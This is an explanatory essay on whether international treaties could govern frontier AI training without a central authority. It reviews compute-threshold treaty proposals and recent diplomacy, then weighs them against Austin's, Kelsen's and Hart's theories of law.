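# Can treaties govern frontier AI without a central authority?

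## What is proposed, and what a national regulator has that a treaty body lacks

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable current artificial intelligence systems. A number of researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit or supervise the development of these systems. Many of them envision an international agency that would do this much as a national regulator licenses nuclear reactors or new medicines. But a national regulator works inside a state, where a legislature gives it powers, courts can hear its cases even if the other side does not want to appear, and police can enforce its orders. No institution has this kind of authority over all states. Whether treaties could still do a regulator's work depends partly on how one defines law and partly on how states behave.

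Most of the proposals regulate training runs. A current AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and ten thousand times as many, 2 × 10^25, for GPT-4, released in 2023.

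A compute threshold is a line on this scale above which a training run needs permission or is banned. Computation serves as a proxy for dangerous abilities because it can be estimated before training, when nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and because more computation tends to bring more ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore treats thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield et al. generally set lower thresholds, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

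Thresholds become outdated, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held for three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 took. Anyone who writes a threshold into law therefore also has to arrange for someone to keep updating it.

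### One licence, from statute to seizure

Under the national scheme Belfield outlines, a developer would need a licence to begin a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and an agency could adjust that threshold as the technology changes. Once enacted, the statute would bind the country's developers without their consent, even those that had lobbied against it.

The developer applies for a licence and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants have to produce. The agency grants the licence on condition that the run stay under 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Some months into the run, the data centre's usage reports do not match the plan. Inspectors arrive, with a warrant in case the developer refuses them entry, and conclude that the run has exceeded its limit, so the agency orders the developer to stop.

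The developer replies that the inspectors were wrong to count post-training, the later stage in which engineers refine a model that already works. This is a fair dispute, since researchers disagree over whether a threshold should cover post-training, as Scholefield and colleagues note. The developer goes to court, and the court settles what the statute means. If the agency wins and the developer still doesn't stop, the developer faces fines, then perhaps contempt proceedings against its directors, and finally officers seize the chips.

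The story involves five functions: making rules, applying them to firms, finding facts, judging breach and enforcing. The agency did not perform all of them. A legislature made its basic rule, a court had the last word on breach, and the people who removed the chips worked for neither the agency nor the developer. Without those three, the agency's engineers could have written to the developer but not forced it to comply.

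Few cases reach seizure, because the developer's lawyers can anticipate it. Belfield would also let governments act earlier, by allowing only compliant firms to accumulate the huge stocks of advanced chips that a frontier training run needs. This matters for treaties because governments can restrict chips without forcibly entering a developer's premises.

### How a treaty binds

A state differs from the developer because it takes on its treaty duties by consent, usually by signing a text and then ratifying it. It must then perform the treaty in good faith under the rule of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), set out in Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent.

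Both articles rest on sovereign equality, a founding principle of the UN Charter, which means that no state is legally superior to another. Likewise, the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction in some form.

Treaties also generally bind states, not companies. If the United States joined a treaty that capped training runs, the cap would apply to a laboratory in San Francisco through American law. Of the five functions, applying rules to firms is therefore the one that a treaty body would most naturally leave to national governments.

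International bodies can make binding decisions, because a state may agree in advance to accept a council's votes or a tribunal's rulings, including ones it turns out to dislike. But the international order lacks a central institution, meaning a legislature, court or executive whose decisions bind every subject without that subject's consent and are then carried out.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) falls outside this definition, although it has a director general, a board, a budget and inspectors. It monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. But its inspectors enter a country under an agreement that the country has made with the agency. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and acquired such weapons outside it. North Korea joined, left and acquired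 them too, and no decision by the agency could have stopped any of the four.

The UN Security Council comes closest to being an exception, since its decisions under Chapter VII of the Charter bind all UN members. But any of its five permanent members can veto those decisions, and the two countries that lead in AI are both permanent members.

### The proposed institutions

The two most detailed draft treaties come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. Its researchers expect that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The drafts differ in how much they centralise authority.

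The earlier one, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs, on the model of the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention:

- a Conference of the Parties, in which each state has one vote, to set policy and the budget;
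- an Executive Council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states that the Conference elects;
- a Technical Secretariat for the daily work.

The Council would take most decisions by simple majority, so the United States or China could lose a vote on how much computation its own companies may use. It seems doubtful that either government would agree to this. The drafters warn that they are not well versed in international law.

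In November 2025 Scher and colleagues replaced this structure with a looser one. The Executive Council shrinks to two members, the United States and China, with room for others later. It acts by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, oversees training and proposes changes to the technical rules, and either member can veto any of this. Below, "the draft treaty" means the earlier text, and "MIRI's agreement" means the second version of the November 2025 text.

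Under the new design, the two superpowers could never be outvoted, which makes it easier to imagine them joining. Other members would consent only once, when they joined. After that, the two superpowers could use the Council to change the thresholds that apply to laboratories in Brazil, for example, without its further agreement.

Calling the new text an "agreement" does not in itself change its legal status, since under the Vienna Convention any written agreement that is between states and governed by international law is a treaty, whatever its title. A change in the wording could matter more. Under Article I of the draft treaty, each party "shall not develop" superintelligence, but the agreement has "does not develop", and treaty lawyers conventionally reserve "shall" for duties they mean to be binding. Scher and colleagues very probably do intend a binding text, since the agreement keeps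 "shall" in other articles and has provisions on obligations and entry into force, but careful negotiators would restore the word here too.

The core of the agreement is a set of limits on training compute. No party could conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which includes any further training of models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would immediately rule out training at scales developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 took about twenty times the limit.

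A second limit, on hardware, would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. Someone could still cheat with an unmonitored cluster of that size, but would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

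A run in the middle band needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse, so the approval is recognisably a licence. A domestic agency in each country would enforce the agreement's separate restrictions on research, and breaches could lead to sanctions or, in the extreme case, military action by other states.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today. They also concede that the many arms control precedents they cite show that such clauses are feasible, but not that they would be effective here. The second concession matters more, because nearly every article in the drafts relies on precedent.

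Belfield would leave licensing with national governments. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national regimes, monitor them, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states by barring those without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. This is the same lever as in the earlier licence example, applied to a country instead of a developer. Belfield thinks it could work because so few firms operate at each stage of the chip supply chain. Many stages have only one to three, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has six to 59 manufacturers. He grants that the case would be much weaker if frontier training stopped needing so much hardware in one place.

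Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This proposal comes closest of all to the regulator in the story, but it is unclear what force a pause order would have, because an institute in London has no power over a company in Hangzhou unless Chinese law grants it.

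The scheme also relies heavily on the tests, but Scholefield and colleagues report the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Some proposals in their review go further and reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory, which would make the treaty body a developer as well.

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote cooperation, widen access to AI and bring national rules closer together. He proposed no compute threshold or licensing power for it. It is the only one of these proposals that comes from a major government, and the only one that would not restrict training runs.

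### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The bodies governments have set up so far produce evidence and discussion. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. IT-Online reports that the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

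The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun their own talks. In September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In MIRI's staged route to a full agreement, channels between senior officials come in the second stage, and negotiations over verifiable limits on training come only after that.

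The same month, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at Trump's invitation. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. Its industry signatories are companies, so it is not a treaty.

At a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

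The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as something countries could use to build up their own safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said before the summit, as quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN is not presenting the framework as a step towards a world regulator, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

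Some governments want to go further. Norway and Finland have issued a call for the control of frontier models, and its signatories include 32 states and the European Commission, according to Global Issues. President Macron of France told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of a separate Paris call before they get access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the sale of a model to be conditional on a right to cut it off in an emergency, allAfrica reports. Both suggestions resemble Belfield's chip lever more than a court order, because a government can withhold access to its market without asking any world authority first. The General Assembly is due to meet on 15 December.

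If states signed something like MIRI's agreement, it would raise three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether it would be law at all, with no sovereign to command it and no police to enforce it. The second is whether it would belong to a legal system, with shared rules for making, changing and applying other rules, or would be one more bargain among many. The third is whether it would work, meaning that the forbidden training runs would not happen.

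Whether a rule is law is a separate question from whether people follow it. A speed limit is still law if every driver ignores it, and companies may keep the White House accord even though it is not law. The lack of an international sovereign may therefore bear on whether treaties are law, but showing that states would break the proposed treaty takes separate evidence.

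## Law as commands backed by force: Austin and Kelsen on international law

The best-known argument that treaties are not law comes from John Austin's *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). Austin defined law as rules that a sovereign makes for its own subjects, which excludes treaties because sovereigns are not one another's subjects.

Austin was an English barrister who held a chair at the new University of London until 1835. His ideas became influential only after his death, when his widow republished his lectures. He was a legal positivist, meaning that he thought what the law is depends on social facts and not on its moral merit. The facts that mattered to him were who can hurt whom and who habitually obeys whom.

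### From command to sovereign

Austin starts by defining a command as an expressed wish that someone do or refrain from something, made by a party who is able and willing to harm them if they disregard it. The wording doesn't matter, so even a polite request is a command if it meets these conditions, and an order that doesn't is only a wish. Austin calls the threatened harm a sanction, and says that being under a duty means being exposed to a sanction.

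The harm can be slight and unlikely, since "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough to create a duty. But rewards don't count, because they persuade people without obliging them. On this definition, Belfield's proposed agency could not create a duty by offering its members a share in AI's benefits, however attractive that share was.

A command is a law if it covers a whole class of acts. When Parliament forbids the export of corn, it makes a law. When a shortage leads it to stop corn already loaded in the ports, it issues a particular command. Similarly, a ban on all training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be general, and an order to halt one run in Shenzhen would not.

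Parents and clubs also issue general commands, so Austin limits law in the strict sense, which he calls positive law, to the commands of a sovereign. A sovereign is a definite person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. A viceroy is not sovereign, even if the people of his province habitually obey him, because he obeys the ruler who appointed him. The French government obeyed the allied armies that occupied France in 1815, but too briefly and too rarely to lose its sovereignty.

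Positive law is what a sovereign commands its own subjects to do, whether directly or through subordinates, so there can be no positive law between governments. If the United States habitually obeyed some higher body, it would no longer be an independent state, and as long as it doesn't, nobody can make positive law for it.

### A cap on training runs as positive morality

Austin classed the rules between states as "positive morality", where "positive" means that people actually hold the rules, whether or not they are good. The class also includes the rules of clubs, the code of honour among gentlemen and the dictates of fashion. He thought that international law consists of opinions current among nations, and that governments that violate it have reason to fear general hostility.

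A judge who sentences a thief under a statute carries out the sovereign's command. If a state offends against international opinion, another state may well punish it, but does so of its own accord, and nobody can say beforehand which state will act.

This fits custom better than it fits a modern treaty, which has definite authors and may name the body that responds to a breach. Austin's theory has room for such cases only because he admits in his preface that his first lecture was wrong to describe all positive morality as law "improperly so called". If one government threatens to harm another unless it follows a general rule, the first has issued a real command, and the rule is a law in the proper sense. The rule still belongs to positive morality, because the threatened government is not the other's subject.

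Austin treats the resolutions passed by the assembly of a league of states, such as the German Confederation of his day, as articles of agreement that each government adopts of its own accord. They have legal effect inside a country only through that country's own laws. On this view, the ban on large training runs in MIRI's agreement would be positive morality for the American government, and would become positive law for American laboratories once Congress enacted it.

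If the United States and China lowered Brazil's threshold and threatened it with sanctions for ignoring the change, Austin would call this a command and a law properly so called, but not positive law. He thought Saxony was independent even though it gave in to the great powers' demands, because those demands were few. But MIRI's agreement would require continuous monitoring of every large cluster in Brazil. It is unclear how many instructions a government can follow before its obedience becomes a habit, and Austin conceded that his definition could not settle every case.

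The theory does rule out a treaty body that makes positive law for independent countries. If members carry out a league's decisions only because each chooses to, those decisions are morality rather than law. If the league enforces them against its members, Austin says, the members have become one composite state, like the United States of America. Giving an AI agency more inspectors, or even an army, would not get around this, because members that habitually obeyed the agency would no longer be independent.

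Austin's classification does not predict whether states would keep the cap. For him, the size of a sanction and the chance of suffering it affect only how likely people are to obey, not whether they have a duty. If a country fined developers $10,000 for exceeding the threshold, the rule would be positive law, but a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could ignore it. A joint threat by the chip-producing countries to stop supplying any state that breaks the cap might end a national AI programme, even though Austin would class it as positive morality.

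Austin remarks in passing that the state's sanctions are "surer or more cogent" than those of morality. This is plausible if we compare police with public disapproval within one country. But he offers no evidence about treaties, and he also thought that people exposed to others' displeasure commonly avoid what those others condemn.

Austin's reasons for denying that treaties are law also apply to the parts of a constitution meant to restrain the sovereign. He holds that no law can limit the sovereign, since nobody stands above it, and that a sovereign's attempt to bind its successors creates positive morality at most. Few lawyers would now accept that these parts of a constitution are not law. According to Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, scholars generally regard Austin as the last influential writer to deny that international law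 is law, and Hart's objection that many legal rules confer powers instead of giving orders did much to discredit the command theory.

### Kelsen's coercive order

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, also a positivist, agreed with Austin that law involves force, but he thought law could exist without a sovereign.

Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), compares law with morality and religion. All three forbid murder, but morality only forbids it, while religion adds a punishment from a superhuman authority. A legal order provides that if someone commits murder, a person designated by the order shall use force against the murderer. Neighbours may also shun the murderer, and fear of this may deter more people than prison does, but no rule organises the shunning.

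Kelsen defines law as a coercive order, a set of rules about who may use force and on what conditions. He calls the wrongful act a delict and the authorised response a sanction. The two can be physically identical. A robber and a bailiff both take property by force, but the law authorises only the bailiff.

Austin has trouble explaining why some commands are binding and others are not. A bandit who demands money at gunpoint meets all of Austin's conditions for a command, but Kelsen points out that the demand is not binding. A father's instruction to his child is binding, and would be even if he had no power to enforce it, because another rule gives him the authority to issue it. Kelsen traces the authority of each norm to another norm, ending in a basic norm that lawyers presuppose.

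A treaty that caps training runs binds its parties because they agreed to it, and agreements bind because of *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule of customary law that agreements must be kept. Custom binds because of the basic norm of international law, which for Kelsen was roughly that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. None of this requires a central authority to give orders. But Kelsen has no argument that would force a sceptic to presuppose the basic norm.

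Kelsen also separates validity, which is whether a rule is binding law, from efficacy, which is whether people obey it or officials apply it. The rule against theft remains valid when a thief escapes. But a rule is valid only if it belongs to a legal order that is effective on the whole, and Kelsen thought that a single rule also loses its validity if nobody obeys or applies it for long enough. A cap on training runs would remain valid after one secret violation, and probably after several, but not after decades in which every major power ignored it and no one objected.

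### Reprisals, war and self-help

Kelsen's definition of law requires sanctions, and he identified two in international law, reprisals and war, in *General Theory* and again in *Principles of International Law* (1952). A reprisal is a limited act against another state's interests that would be unlawful if it were not a response to an earlier wrong. War is the unlimited version. Since general international law permits reprisals against any breach, a treaty is backed by a sanction even if it has no enforcement clause.

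War was harder for Kelsen to treat as a sanction. It can be one only if international law forbids states to go to war except against a wrongdoer. This is the old doctrine of just war, and many lawyers denied that there was any such rule. Kelsen pointed out that governments going to war nearly always claim that the other side has wronged them. He also cited treaties such as the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy. But he admitted that one could read the evidence either way and that the choice was ultimately political. One of his reasons for choosing the just war doctrine was that international law would otherwise not be law, but this gives someone who doubts that it is law no reason to accept the doctrine.

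This part of the theory is also out of date. Since 1945 the UN Charter has prohibited the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so a state responding alone to a broken treaty is limited to countermeasures short of force. Kelsen's general account still applies, because he defines a sanction as a harm that the law authorises against the wrongdoer's will, with physical force only if necessary. Suspending trade rights that another treaty guarantees would qualify.

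Inside a state, a court orders the sanction and officers carry it out. Under general international law, the injured state does both. Kelsen calls such an order decentralised, and compares it with societies that had no courts, in which custom allowed a murdered man's relatives to kill the murderer. The two killings look alike, but custom authorised the second, so Kelsen says the avenger acted as an organ of the community, much as an executioner does in a state. He calls this kind of law primitive, and thinks international law could develop out of it as national law did.

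The comparison is a decent answer to Austin. Austin said that whoever punishes a breach of international opinion acts of his own accord and that nobody can identify him in advance. If Kelsen is right, a rule can authorise the punisher and identify him as the wronged party.

This answer is less convincing for a cap on training runs, however. In a village, everyone knows who a murdered man's relatives are, and so who may respond. A state that secretly trains a model above the cap may have endangered every other state equally without yet harming any of them. Unless the treaty specified who may respond, each party might wait for another to take on the burden of responding.

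The deeper weakness, which Kelsen stressed, is that each state judges its own case. Suppose American analysts infer from a data centre's electricity use that a Chinese company has completed a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. China replies that the centre was only serving existing models to customers. The United States suspends some Chinese trade rights as a reprisal. China considers itself innocent, so it treats the suspension as a breach and suspends American rights in return. The American measure is a sanction and the Chinese one a delict if the run took place, and the reverse if it didn't. Nobody has the authority to decide which it is.

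Enforcement also depends on strength. A small country can do little about even a good case against the United States, which can punish a small country on a bad one. Kelsen accepted this, but replied that blood revenge had the same defect, since the murderer's family might be stronger than the victim's, and that a crude legal technique is still a legal technique. This seems right, but it also means that a treaty's status as law is much less reassuring than one might have hoped.

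### A court before a parliament or a police force

In 1943, Kelsen argued that progress would be slow as long as governments in a dispute could decide the question of law for themselves. His remedy, in *Peace Through Law* (1944), written while the Allies were planning what became the United Nations, was an international court with compulsory jurisdiction, meaning that one member state could take another to court whether or not the other consented to that particular case. According to E-IR, an online publication on international relations, his programme began with a judiciary, followed by agencies with executive power and eventually a legislature.

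His case for this order was partly diplomatic. He thought governments would not hand their armies to a world state or take laws from a world parliament. But they had already signed many arbitration treaties, and a court would only hold them to law they already recognised. He also blamed the League of Nations' failure partly on its design, which put a political council at the centre instead of the court.

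Kelsen also argued from history, believing that national law had gone through the same steps. At first, the avenger decided for himself that someone had wronged him. Later he had to prove it to a tribunal, although he still carried out the judgment himself. Central powers that executed judgments came next, and legislatures later still, so for a long time courts applied custom. If so, an international court with no police force would be a normal stage in the growth of a legal system. However, Kelsen's draft charter for a new league had a council of great powers enforce its court's decisions.

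He also rejected the common view that some disputes are too political for judges. If no rule forbids what a state has done, a court can say so and dismiss the claim. This could be useful under an AI treaty. If the treaty did not mention post-training, a court could rule that the parties were free to do it, and they would know they had to amend the treaty to set a limit.

Kelsen's history is only partly right. Courts did come before parliaments in many places. In England, Henry II's judges travelled the country in the twelfth century, decades before Parliament existed. But they were the king's judges, his sheriffs carried out their orders, and he issued new rules for them to apply, so the courts developed under an executive that also legislated. Kelsen's sequence fits small societies without rulers better. But even in those societies, a quarrel between villagers of similar strength who must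 keep living side by side is a poor guide to a quarrel between nuclear powers.

Events have not supported the diplomatic argument either. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, many smaller states wanted the new International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it. Several international courts have compulsory jurisdiction today, mostly over one subject or one region. E-IR takes the more hopeful view that humanity is already on its way to world peace through law, but eight decades after the conference, no world executive or legislature has grown out of these courts.

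A court without an executive would probably be of no use against a government that had decided to break the treaty openly and could bear the consequences. A council of great powers would not help much if the government that lost the case sat on it, and under an AI treaty that government might well be the United States or China.

But not every dispute is like this. In the data centre example, China may be telling the truth, or the two governments may honestly disagree about what counts as a training run. A judgment would then give whichever side was wrong a way to back down. It could also influence the Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that advanced chip factories need. If they had to decide whether to join a boycott of China, they would give more weight to a ruling by independent judges than to an American accusation.

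For AI, the larger problem with starting from a court is time. Cases before the International Court of Justice often take years and a training run takes months, so the judges would need the power to order a pause while they heard the evidence. The threshold they applied would also go out of date and, if nobody could update it, would be nearly useless long before Kelsen's legislature existed. Judges do make law, and Austin thought society could not have managed otherwise, but they could not honestly interpret a treaty threshold of 10^24 as 10^23.

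### Is a treaty without a central enforcer law?

Austin would say that treaties cannot govern frontier AI without a central authority, but he would say the same of any treaty between independent states, however well they enforced it. Even if every state kept a treaty for a century, he would class it as positive morality rather than law.

Kelsen would say that treaties can be law without a central authority, because law only needs someone authorized to respond to a breach, and that can be the injured state. His account is also more useful to treaty drafters than Austin's. They cannot put a sovereign above the United States and China, but they can specify who may respond to a forbidden training run, what they may do, and who must first determine that it took place.

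## Hart's test: rules about rules, and officials who apply them

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford professor of jurisprudence H. L. A. Hart agreed with Kelsen that treaties can bind states that have no sovereign above them. But he thought international law was only a set of rules and not a legal system, because it lacked the rules about rules, and the officials to apply them, that make national law a system. If he was right, an international AI agency would lack these rules and officials as well as a police force.

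Hart was a positivist like Austin and Kelsen, but he thought Austin had confused rules with habits. Many people in an office may leave at five, but nobody blames a colleague who stays until six. If the colleague then drives home on the wrong side of the road, other drivers object, and everyone involved regards the objection as justified. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view, meaning that people use a rule as a standard for judging themselves and others.

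People can obey a rule without taking this view of it, for instance because they fear a fine. Austin's theory accounts only for obedience, so it cannot explain why a new king's first order is law before anyone has formed a habit of obeying him. A rule must already determine who the next lawmaker is.

### A community with only primary rules

Hart imagines a community with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members share rules against violence, theft and deception, and enforce them through general disapproval. These are primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do. Hart thought that a small group with close family ties, common beliefs and stable surroundings could live this way, but that any other group would run into trouble.

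Suppose the United States, China and a few other governments came to accept, without any treaty, that nobody should carry out very large training runs. One of them then keeps its main run to the usual size but does an enormous amount of post-training. The others have no authoritative text to check and no official to ask whether this is allowed, a defect Hart calls uncertainty.

Hart's remedy for doubts about the rules is a rule of recognition, which sets out what counts as law. It can be as simple as a rule that whatever appears on a certain public list is binding. For Hart, the decisive step is accepting the written text as the proper way to settle those doubts, rather than writing the rules down.

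Meanwhile, algorithms improve and the accepted limit becomes outdated. The governments have no procedure for lowering it, so they can only wait while practice and opinion slowly shift. Hart calls such rules static. His remedy is a rule of change, which gives some person or body the power to make new rules and repeal old ones. Rules of change also let private parties alter their own obligations, as two companies do when they sign a contract.

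Then one government accuses another of a secret training run. As in the earlier data centre example, nobody has the authority to settle the dispute, so whichever government feels wronged has to retaliate alone. Hart calls this defect inefficiency. A rule of adjudication cures it by specifying who decides whether someone has broken a rule and what procedure they follow. Most legal systems also reserve punishment for officials.

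Rules of recognition, change and adjudication are secondary rules, or rules about rules. Hart thought the best way to understand a legal system was as a union of primary and secondary rules.

A rule of recognition differs from every other rule in the system because no further rule makes it valid. A British judge applies a statute because Parliament enacted it. If someone asks why Parliament's enactments are law, the judge can only answer that British courts and officials treat them as law. Unlike Kelsen's basic norm, which lawyers presuppose, Hart's rule of recognition is a fact about how officials behave that an observer can check.

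Hart gives two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Private citizens must generally obey the primary rules, for whatever reason. Officials must accept the secondary rules as common standards, and criticise their own and one another's lapses. The system will survive if an engineer keeps a training run under the national limit only because she fears prison, but it would not last long if judges stopped agreeing about whose statutes to apply.

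### Why Hart thought international law binds without a world police

In the last chapter of his book, Hart considers doubts that international law is law. He had already rejected the idea that having an obligation means being likely to suffer for breaking it. The lack of a world police force therefore doesn't show that states have no obligations.

But Hart's own theory raised a harder problem. In the previous chapter he had argued that, given what people are like, any national legal system has to restrict violence and organise sanctions, because otherwise those who obey voluntarily would be at the mercy of those who don't. *The Question To Be Faced Is One of Fact* (Bisogni, 2021) points out that the sceptic in Hart's final chapter uses this same argument to ask why organised sanctions wouldn't also be necessary between states.

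Hart answers that states are in a different position from individuals. People are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest has to sleep, so a law-abiding majority can punish a wrongdoer at little risk to itself. People are also often tempted to use violence, because they have many chances and may not get caught. States are very unequal, so sanctions against the strongest might fail or do more harm than the original breach. A war between states is public, may draw in other countries and has an unpredictable outcome, so a government has reasons to hold back even if nobody has promised to punish it.

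Hart's point about sanctions applies to training runs, because the states most able to exceed a limit are also the hardest to punish. But the natural deterrent he counted on is missing. A government cannot hide an invasion, but it may hope to hide a training run, which exposes it to none of the dangers of battle. If its leaders believe that the first country to build a more advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage, they will also be strongly tempted to exceed the limit. Hart can therefore explain how a training cap could bind a superpower without a police force, but he gives little reason to expect the superpower to comply.

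Another objection is that only its own will can bind a sovereign state. Hart replies that sovereignty is just the independence that international law leaves to a state. A state can bind itself by promising only if a rule already makes promises binding. General international law also binds new states that never agreed to it, and nobody doubted that it bound Iraq in 1932 or Israel in 1948 when they came into existence.

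Hart also rejects Austin's label of "positive morality" for international law. Governments in a legal dispute mostly cite treaties, precedents and legal writers, often without accusing each other of immorality. Many of the rules are morally neutral. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is not morally better than one of 1.1 × 10^24, but a treaty needs an exact number. A conference can also vote to change that number on a chosen date, which it could not do with a moral duty.

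### A set of rules, not a system

Hart then compares the form of international law with that of national law. He finds that international law has no legislature, compulsory courts or officially organised sanctions, and no rule of recognition. *Pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) cannot be that rule, because customary rules bind states without any agreement. Kelsen's basic norm, that states should behave as they have customarily behaved, seems to Hart to add nothing to the fact that states accept certain rules.

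Hart concludes that the rules of international law form a set, not a system. In a set, each rule binds because the community accepts it, so people have to wait and see whether a new rule will become binding. In a system, the rule of recognition settles this in advance, so a statute is valid on the day it comes into force even if half the country dislikes it. Hart calls the rule of recognition a luxury, since a society can have binding rules without one.

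A training cap could exist without an agreed rule for determining which limits are binding, but such a rule would be very useful. If a treaty's council lowered the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, governments and laboratories would need to know that day whether the new limit was binding. If they had to wait to find out, developers could complete the training runs the council meant to stop.

Some writers had argued that a treaty among many states could bind states that never joined it. Hart wrote that if states generally recognised this, such treaties would be legislation and international law would have its own criteria of validity, which would bring it closer to being a system.

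### Functions instead of forms

Payandeh accepts Hart's three defects of a primitive order (uncertainty, rigidity and inefficiency) but denies that remedying them requires institutions that resemble a parliament or a high court. If remedying these defects turns a primitive order into a legal system, then an international order that remedies them by other means is equally a legal system. He therefore proposes to compare legal orders by the functions they perform rather than by the form of their institutions.

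Payandeh thinks international law now performs these functions, though far from perfectly. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lists treaties, custom and general principles as sources of law, and he sees this list as stating a rule of recognition. The Security Council has made general rules for all UN members, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges them to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Many specialised courts and tribunals now give binding rulings.

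Payandeh adds that national constitutional law has gaps too. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a treaty without Senate approval, yet people still accept that the United States has a legal system.

In *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?* (2017), the fullest recent defence of Hart's chapter, the philosopher David Lefkowitz replies that constitutional disputes usually leave most of a country's law settled. American courts continued to try thefts after the Supreme Court refused to rule on Carter's treaty. In international law, by contrast, uncertainty about who decides affects a much larger share of the rules.

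Payandeh's better argument concerns rules that nobody practises. The UN Charter requires members to make armed forces available to the Security Council, and they have never done so. If an international rule binds only because states accept it and act on it, this one is in doubt. But lawyers regard it as valid because it is in a treaty that states ratified. A new AI treaty would be in the same position. Nobody would have practised it on the day it entered into force, but any foreign ministry's lawyers would say that it bound the parties.

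Hart could answer that states accept the rule that treaties bind. But a rule about how to make other rules is a secondary rule, and Hart doubted that international law had any.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a similar criticism in 2013. When two states sign a treaty, they deliberately change their obligations, much as two companies do with a contract, and Hart explained contracts by secondary rules. Waldron concluded that Hart had neglected treaty-making and international institutions, and that Hart's description was inaccurate even for the 1950s. This seems right as a criticism of the view that international law has no secondary rules, but it is unclear whether Hart held that view.

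### Missing officials or a missing rule?

On Lefkowitz's reading, Hart knew that states could make treaties and that international courts existed. Hart thought international law lacked a division of labour, in which some people identify, change, apply and enforce the rules for everyone else. Treaty-making does not fill this gap, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

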